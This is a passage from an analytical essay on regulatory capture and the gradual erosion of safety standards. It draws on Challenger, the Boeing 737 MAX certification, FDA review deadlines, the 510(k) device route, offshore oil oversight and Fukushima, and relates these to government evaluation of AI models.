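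Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passengers and timetable, and about harbour design, had each made sense to the people responsible, who were trying to save money or time. Together, they left the ship in a state where a single ordinary lapse could capsize it. Rasmussen argued that without that lapse, another would probably have caused the accident later.

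Something similar could happen in AI testing. A government evaluator with few staff might drop a slow test because the developer already runs one. The developer might shorten its own version because the government is now checking, and neither would see any immediate effect.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, described a related process he called practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. He studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews routinely stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used an identification code that was wrong for the area. These habits caused no trouble while the two groups rarely met, but became deadly when they did meet and each assumed that the other was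 following the written rules.

Rasmussen's model explains why the drift tends to go in one direction. Snook adds that people can drift from the official routine without much cost pressure, simply because a local one works better. Either process could weaken an evaluation centre even if its staff had no wish to please the industry.

### A worked illustration

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose government testing protects the public from a dangerous AI model only if the rules cover the model, the developer submits it, the evaluators detect the danger and somebody acts on the finding. These steps match the four decisions on which a government can make a concession. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that the whole process works is their product:

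0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The table shows what happens if every step becomes a tenth less reliable, and then a tenth less reliable again.

| Step | At first | After one round of cuts | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is covered | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.77 |
| Developer submits it | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.77 |
| Evaluators detect the danger | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Somebody acts on the finding | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.77 |
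| **Whole process succeeds** | **77%** | **51%** | **33%** |

A single cut looks modest because the process would still succeed 69% of the time if only one step became a tenth less reliable. The official responsible might also have a good reason for the change. But after two rounds of such cuts at every step, the process would fail for two out of three dangerous models.

When one safety check backs up another, the effects of weakening both compound. Suppose two independent checks each catch 70% of dangers. Each misses 30%, so 9% (0.30 × 0.30) get past both. If each check weakens and catches only 55%, about 20% (0.45 × 0.45) get past both. Each check catches about a fifth fewer dangers than before, but more than twice as many escape detection.

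The second concession also does more harm than the first. Weakening one check raises the share of missed dangers by 4.5 percentage points, from 9% to 13.5%. Weakening the other then adds nearly seven points. An official who weakens the second check while assuming that the first is still at full strength will underestimate the harm, as Rasmussen's model predicts.

This assumes the two checks fail independently, which is often untrue. Two evaluators may both test a version of a model whose filters hide the same danger. If filters hide 10% of dangers from both evaluators, and each still catches 70% overall, about 14% will get past both checks. If the two checks always miss the same dangers, 30% get through and the second check adds nothing. Challenger's seals had this problem. Cold stiffened both rings, and the movement that widened the gap at the first ring could also loosen the second. Thiokol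 and Marshall nevertheless kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly.

Shared causes affect the four-step process differently. If the figures are averages across all models, and the same few developers escape at every step, the failures overlap. The process could then succeed up to 81% of the time after the first round of cuts, instead of 51%. But the developers who escape may be the ones with the most to hide. A single cause, such as a budget cut, can also weaken several steps at once.

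The illustration leaves out other safeguards, such as a developer's own tests, and assumes that nobody restores a weakened step. It shows how concessions add up but does not estimate how well any real government tests AI.

### Telling erosion from learning

After an accident, investigators know which exception mattered, so every step towards it can look like erosion. At the time, Challenger's seals were one problem among many. Vaughan points out that unexpected faults appeared on many parts of the shuttle on every mission. Her two main cases both ended in disaster, and so did the examples Rasmussen cites, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Harmless waivers don't get public inquiries, so these studies cannot show how often small exceptions lead to accidents.

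The evidence on the night before the launch was also ambiguous. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who argued for a delay, told the Presidential Commission that the temperature data were "not totally conclusive". Feynman observed at the hearings that even if someone had claimed to prove that cold would make every seal fail, they would have been wrong, because five of the seals held.

But the warnings came before the accident. Ray objected to the design before the shuttle first flew. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failure in a joint between segments could kill people. If the joint's first ring failed as the nozzle ring had, he wrote, it was a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold. The commission concluded that a briefing at NASA headquarters in August was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

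Some relaxations reflect real learning. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a very wide margin, which people under pressure will erode in unpredictable ways. An AI evaluator might find that half the questions in a test no longer provide any information, and dropping them would save time without reducing safety.

Erosion is not inevitable, because standards can also tighten. After Challenger, NASA reviewed its whole list of critical parts, began recording every anomaly to follow trends, and gave astronauts a say in launch decisions. Some of these gains did not last. Vaughan reports that budget and policy decisions by the White House and Congress helped undo them, and that programmes still funded the local safety offices that oversaw them.

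One way to tell learning from erosion is to look at how an organisation responds when its predictions fail. Thiokol had said that a burn could not exceed 0.090 inches, and then found one of 0.171. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the analysis for the other joints. He replied that Marshall had attributed the burn to the old, weaker leak check used on that joint. An organisation that was learning would have treated the failed prediction as a reason to reconsider the whole argument for flying.

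A test that tries to produce the feared failure is much stronger evidence than a record of exceptions that haven't yet led to one, and the analysis should include normal cases as well as damaged ones. Officials should compare each new exception with the original standard, because the change will nearly always look small next to the previous exception. A standard that sometimes gets stricter before an accident is also a good sign. If new evidence only leads to looser rules, pressure is probably influencing how people read it.

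A government that wanted to shorten its review of AI models could test the shorter version first. Its evaluators could state in advance how many missed dangers they would tolerate, run both versions on the same models, and publish the results. If the short version found nearly everything the long one did, shortening the review would be reasonable. Without such a comparison, a year with no serious incident would be weak evidence that the shorter review was safe.

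## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing employees had done most of the checks on the design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, called the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, was milder. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had serious gaps.

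### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The FAA has delegated some of its checks for more than 50 years. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), the main reason is that the industry has more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers, more than the agency's employees can oversee. A manufacturer's engineers also know its products better than officials do, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate work for the same reason.

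Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees. Many worked for the manufacturer, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised the work. With its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the agency began to authorise whole companies instead. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an experienced company appoints and manages the people who act for the FAA. The rule also widened the range of tasks companies could take on and made more companies eligible.

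The FAA said it needed the programme to standardise its oversight, and supervising one organisation takes less work than supervising hundreds of engineers. The manufacturers' trade association, GAMA (2005), called the rule a "win-win situation". Companies were meant to approve familiar, low-risk designs while FAA engineers concentrated on anything new or critical to safety.

About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act as the FAA's representatives. Company managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one for every 62 representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior, and the engineers also had certification work of their own. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel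 of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel found that Boeing's procedures had kept the representatives from communicating freely with the FAA.

The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX programme went on. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 (32%) and 79 of 91 by November 2016 (87%), four months before the FAA approved the aircraft. The FAA at first kept responsibility for some of the safety documents for the software involved in both crashes, but later gave it to Boeing.

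Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and one passenger in total was killed. Defenders of delegation could cite this excellent record, but it is weak evidence for the new programme because the FAA had approved the designs of most aircraft in service before the programme took full effect in 2009. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the programme, and both were later grounded over safety problems.

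There were also warnings. In 2015 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that FAA overseers often recorded paperwork errors instead of serious risks. That December, the FAA settled 13 investigations of Boeing, mostly about known faults that the company had corrected slowly or not at all. Boeing paid $12 million and promised that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would not advocate for the company. In February 2017 three unions told the FAA that it was unrealistic to expect a company with a large financial stake to always judge its own compliance correctly.

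### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer can amend an existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. Changed parts, and any areas the changes affect, must meet current safety rules, while the rest can meet older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception where meeting a current rule would be impractical or add little to safety.

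Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737, and the FAA decided in July 2012 that together they made the MAX a significantly different product. The rules then in force therefore applied unless Boeing obtained exceptions. One of those rules would have required the MAX to have a modern crew alerting system, as every other Boeing airliner on sale did. Such a system displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first.

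In a presentation that the House Transportation Committee obtained, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost of a modern alerting system was "not commensurate with degree of safety improvement". They wanted the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story", and agreement from the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. The FAA granted Boeing an exception. Boeing had a reasonable argument for it, because many pilots fly several versions of the 737 and may make fewer mistakes if the cockpits are alike. But some experts think a modern alerting system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

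Boeing also had a large financial reason to keep the MAX similar to its predecessor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, and any feature that looked new risked prompting that requirement. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract.

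Experts disagree about how much the older certificate mattered. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that this was "utterly incorrect", because the aircraft had escaped many rules written since 1967. The international panel found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule worked only for separate changes and not for their cumulative effects. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by presenting each new model as a small update of one that officials had already reviewed.

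### MCAS from design to delivery

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. In some conditions this made the nose pitch up, which can cause a stall, when the wings no longer produce enough lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The first version could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time, and acted only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres, when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air and the force of the turn were both unusually high.

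Boeing mentioned MCAS briefly in its 2012 application. That November, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the FAA's representatives at the company knew about it. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents.

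In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An FAA representative at Boeing agreed. In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, the device that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and Boeing did not change the design.

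On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and at low speed it no longer needed the second measurement. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed had the weaker version in mind and did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

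Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. In June 2016, after a test flight, an FAA representative at the company raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who countered MCAS could gradually put the aircraft badly out of balance. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved the redesign, later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly.

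An alert was supposed to warn pilots if the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017. Boeing put off the repair until 2020 with the consent of an FAA representative, and it did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

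In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

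### What the investigators concluded

Some of the House Transportation Committee's evidence came from the staff who did the certifying. In a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted during the busiest period of the MAX's certification, 39% of the FAA representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures do not show how many representatives gave in to the pressure.

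In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee complained that companies kept "going up the chain until they get the answers they want". However, 71% of all respondents said their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

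The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. This is the committee's most direct evidence of capture, but neither problem caused the crashes.

The DOT Office of Inspector General emphasized gaps in guidance and communication more than the House committee did. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee's staff wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" by letting the MAX keep flying after that crash. The inspector general later found that the FAA's response was consistent with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, as HSToday reported.

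The Justice Department treated the FAA largely as a victim. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of the company's technical pilots had misled FAA officials about MCAS. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged.

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, even after the crashes, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The FAA replied that many of the allegations in the investigators' report were unsubstantiated.

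In reply to the House report, Boeing said it had made mistakes, learned hard lessons and changed how it handled safety. The FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements and had already begun some. Both had earlier suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the rules. The House staff treated this defence as evidence against the rules, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the DOT Office of Inspector General, but the inspector general still warned that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

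### Repairs since 2019

In November 2019 the FAA took back the power to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, which it had delegated to Boeing employees. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. The MAX began returning to service in late 2020 with software that compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. These provisions directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they still rely on the company to recognise and report which systems are critical.

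The act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots were safer with the same cockpit in every version, much as Boeing had argued in 2012. This time, however, elected politicians made the exception in public, and in return they required Boeing to add other safety improvements to the MAX fleet.

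On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and listed the FAA's ineffective oversight of the factory as a contributing factor. Four years earlier, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX, but this did little good because the missing bolts were hidden behind a cabin wall.

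In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this power, letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The agency said its inspectors would have more time to watch production. That is a sensible reason after the door-panel failure, but the public will benefit only if the inspectors use the time that way.

The wider programme has survived. Its rules, published in the government's online code as the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), were still in force in July 2026. Since 2021 the office that coordinates oversight of these companies has reported directly to the agency's head of aviation safety, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. But the FAA still prefers to supervise organisations rather than individuals. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the trade association NATA,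 reported that a new order would eventually reduce the number of individual designees because managing organisations was "more efficient".

### Capture, incapacity and drift

The decisions to overrule FAA specialists come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Boeing pressed for a particular result and got it from managers against the advice of the agency's own experts. The growth of delegation is a harder case. In 2012 an FAA manager and a Boeing employee jointly led a committee whose recommendations helped to expand delegation. But Congress had ordered the FAA to work with industry on certification, and a policy that elected politicians have asked for is weaker evidence of capture.

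The FAA's handling of MCAS looks more like information capture than a deliberate favour to Boeing. The FAA depended on the company to tell it what had changed, and Boeing did not tell the officials who needed to know. Boeing could also have deceived an independent regulator, but the FAA had made itself easier to deceive by letting the company manage the people who were supposed to keep the agency informed.

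The FAA's shortage of staff made this worse. Twenty-four engineers could not have followed every Boeing programme closely, and the inspector general found in 2015 that the FAA had no adequate method to work out how many staff it needed. The House committee's findings do not show that Boeing arranged the shortage, although the company benefited from it.

Safety standards also drifted as the FAA delegated one task after another to Boeing, Boeing kept adding to an old design, and MCAS became much more powerful after staff had settled how to describe it. The House committee thought that years of safe flying had made both organisations complacent, which resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA. Comparing the 2016 version of MCAS with the original would have revealed the change immediately, but the FAA officials who approved removing MCAS from the manual did not know that it had changed.

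The causes need different remedies. More engineers would help an overworked agency, and a duty to disclose would help an agency that lacked information. Neither would have settled the disputes over rudder cables and lightning protection, where the FAA's specialists had already found the problems and their managers overruled them.

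## Medicines, medical devices, offshore oil and nuclear power

Several things went wrong in the certification of the 737 MAX, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The causes are easier to separate in four other cases. American drug reviewers depend on industry fees and work to deadlines. A narrow legal test lets many medical devices onto the US market without clinical trials. In offshore oil, one US agency had conflicting duties. Japan's nuclear regulator relied on the companies it oversaw for expertise.

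### Fees and deadlines for new medicines

From the 1970s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that it took too long to approve new medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge manufacturers fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit for a standard drug was 12 months, reduced to ten after 1997, and the limit for a drug that filled an urgent need was six months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

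Companies' fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug review programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The FDA's *FY 2025 PDUFA Financial Report* puts the share at 77% of $1.76 billion in the year to September 2025. By law the fees may only supplement public money, so the FDA cannot use them unless public spending on drug review stays above a floor that rises with inflation. The floor in 2025 was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million of public money. Across the whole agency, though, fee revenue rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2026, while funding from Congress rose by about 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

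A company pays the FDA's application fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the fee does not buy an approval. But the industry does influence the terms of review. Every five years, the industry and the FDA negotiate the agency's performance goals, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. If the FDA missed its goals, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff.

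Daniel Carpenter, whose strict standard of proof for capture appears earlier, studied the effects of these deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Few drugs were withdrawn or given these warnings, so the estimates were very imprecise. For withdrawals, the data were compatible with odds from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high.

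The FDA disputed both the data and the link. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told reporters that "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News, and noted that the agency could also refuse approval. Carpenter admitted some mistakes but said the FDA's records also contained errors. In his corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

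Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. For urgent drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell to about a twelfth of that level by the eighth. Approvals did not bunch like this before 1992, and when the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the bunching moved too. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, compared with other drugs. If 5% of the other drugs later needed such a warning, about 15% of the near-deadline drugs would have needed one.

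Drugs approved just before the deadline may have more problems because reviewers finish the easy drugs early and are left with the difficult ones. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the fee law. They still found more problems among the near-deadline drugs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the deadlines cut short the last discussions, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. In some cases, a longer review might have led to the same approval with a better warning.

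The case for the fees is that slow approval also harms patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that the law's harm was at most about 56,000 life-years. For that upper limit, they attributed every drug withdrawal since the law took effect to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even their least favourable figures give a net gain of about 124,000 life-years.

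Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), a summary from the American economics institute NBER, explains that the benefit is an economic gain converted into life-years. The upper bound on harm excludes drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Because the law introduced fees and deadlines together, the estimate also cannot show whether reviews could have been as fast if taxpayers had paid for the extra reviewers.

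The fee law would be hard to call capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Patients' groups wanted faster decisions as much as the companies did, and Congress has renewed the law six times. At worst, the deadline pressure looks like weak capture, since the public is still far better off with the FDA than without it. A drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, unlike an AI model under the US order of June 2026.

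### Devices that resemble earlier devices

Congress gave the FDA broad power to review medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured thousands of women. The riskiest new devices were supposed to go through "premarket approval", which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and works. Thousands of devices were already on sale, and making new competitors run trials that the older products had never faced would have been unfair. The FDA therefore clears a new device under section 510(k) of the drug and device law if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

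A device cleared in this way can then serve as the comparison for the next one. If each new version of an implant is 5% larger than the last in some important dimension, that dimension more than doubles after 15 versions (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though each change is small. The first device in the chain may never have gone through a trial either, because it was on sale before 1976.

The best-known result is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold it in the United States from 2005 without first having to run a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg linked it through a chain of equivalence claims to 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The chain led back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type surgeons had largely abandoned.

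In some patients the ASR released particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one of its two versions. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate.

The other version of the ASR used the same cup but needed premarket approval in the United States. The FDA could spot the danger when the law required it to look for one. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the agency had refused to approve this version in 2009 because it wanted more safety data.

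The FDA had already asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the 510(k) route. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute concluded that, with some exceptions, the process was not designed to determine whether a device was safe and effective, and that it could not do so as long as the legal test was equivalence. It recommended replacing the process. It did not claim that most cleared devices were dangerous. Many are simple products for which a trial would be a waste of money.

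This looks more like drift built into a statute than capture, because Congress chose the test and the FDA applied it. But the manufacturers' trade association, AdvaMed, defended the process, saying the institute's conclusions did not deserve serious consideration, and the FDA also said the process should not be eliminated. The FAA's rule for derivative aircraft had much the same flaw, because it also dealt with each change separately.

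### The agency that leased the seabed and inspected the rigs

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on the rigs. It brought in about $13 billion a year, so an inspector who stopped a well was delaying his own agency's income. The annual accounts showed that revenue but could not show how many blowouts inspections had prevented.

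In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported "a culture of ethical failure" at an office near Denver. The office handled money rather than safety: it accepted oil and gas from companies in place of cash and sold it. About a third of the staff had taken gifts from oil companies, and some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with people in the industry.

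A second report, in May 2010, dealt with safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Several had accepted meals, hunting trips or tickets to football games, mostly before 2007. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and had found no violations. A source also alleged that inspectors let companies fill in their own inspection forms, but investigators could not confirm this after reviewing hundreds of files. The district manager told them, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." He said most of his inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, which is close to the standard description of cultural capture.

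By the time that report appeared, the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded. The blowout of BP's Macondo well on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people, and the government estimated that nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. The gifts in Lake Charles do not explain the blowout, because a different district office oversaw the well.

The presidential commission on the spill gave a better explanation in *Deep Water* (2011). On the evening of the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The MMS did not require the test or specify how to interpret it. In 1991 the MMS had suggested requiring companies to adopt a formal safety management system. The industry objected and wrote a voluntary standard, and the MMS still had no compulsory one when the well blew out nearly 20 years later.

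The failure to adopt that rule is stronger evidence of corrosive capture than any of the gifts, because the industry sought a particular result and got it. But politicians of both parties had also wanted more drilling and revenue, and had not funded the oversight that deep water required. The MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 installations in the Gulf of Mexico, and even an honest agency of that size would have struggled to oversee them.

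### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials moved between posts in the ministry every few years, so few of them gained the technical knowledge of the power companies' engineers. The result was information capture. A regulator that knows less than the companies it oversees finds it hard to impose a measure that they say is unnecessary.

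On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade".

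Kurokawa's commission had documents to support its finding that the industry had captured its regulators. Since 2006 both the agency and TEPCO had known that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity, but the agency did not make TEPCO act. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The company gave the agency that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

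In the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. According to Kurokawa's commission, the safety commission decided that they did not need to and asked the power companies to write the justification.

The commission thought TEPCO and officials both had a reason to avoid stricter rules. A new requirement would imply that existing plants had been unsafe, which could force the companies to shut reactors and help residents suing to close them. TEPCO wanted to avoid the cost, and officials didn't want to admit that their earlier approvals had been wrong. Of the four cases, this comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is evidence of what the industry wanted, what it did and how policy responded over many years.

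Kurokawa also wrote in the English edition that the disaster was "made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that this excused the individuals responsible. The cultural explanation is also unconvincing because American regulators of oil and aircraft relied on industry in similar ways.

### Disasters, and a reform without one

People usually call a regulator "captured" after a disaster, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Investigators search the failed agency's files and find friendly emails, former colleagues and postponed rules, but they rarely check whether agencies with good safety records have just as many.

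Judging the effects of capture by disasters alone can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that an industry has captured 30 out of 100 regulators, and that over ten years 10% of the captured regulators and 5% of the others have a disaster. There would be about three disasters under captured regulators and three or four under the rest. Capture would double the risk, yet more than half the disasters would happen under regulators that were not captured. About 27 captured regulators would have no disaster, and probably no inquiry.

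Some of the evidence avoids this problem. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that ran into trouble with drugs that did not. Devaney described the MMS's ethical failures 19 months before the blowout, and the FDA requested the review of the 510(k) route before DePuy recalled its hip. But the finding about Japan and most of what is known about the safety side of the MMS came only after the accidents.

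The end of US airline price regulation shows that an industry-friendly regime can also fall without a disaster. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Carpenter and Moss's best candidate for a captured agency, set fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes between states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and granted none. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, and flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost about half as much as flying a similar distance between Boston and Washington.

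Senator Edward Kennedy publicised that comparison in hearings in 1975, with the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer as his adviser. President Jimmy Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the board in 1977, and Kahn began allowing discounts and new routes before Congress changed the law. Most large airlines fought the reform, though United supported it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

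Stigler's theory does not easily explain this, because a small, organised industry lost to millions of passengers who each had a little to gain. Peltzman suggested in 1989 that the airlines had less to defend by the time they lost, since they had spent much of their protected profit on meals and half-empty flights to compete for passengers. High inflation made cheaper fares popular. A good comparison, a determined senator and a chairman who disagreed with his own agency's policy also helped.

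Airline reform is only a partial counterexample for safety. It removed rules instead of strengthening them, and it left safety with the FAA. Passengers could also see what the regime cost them in the price of a ticket, while someone trying to tighten a weak safety regime before an accident would have no evidence as visible as a half-price flight.

### What changed afterwards

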